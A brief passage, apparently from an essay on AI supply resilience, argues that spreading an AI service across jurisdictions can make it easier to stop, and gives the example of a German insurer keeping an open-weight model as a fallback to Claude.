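Adding jurisdictions can even make a service easier to stop. For example, either Washington or Berlin could end a German insurer's use of Claude on a server in Frankfurt. The insurer is better protected if it also keeps an open-weight model on a European company's machines. After an order like June's, it would lose the better model, but its clerks could still process claims with the open-weight one.
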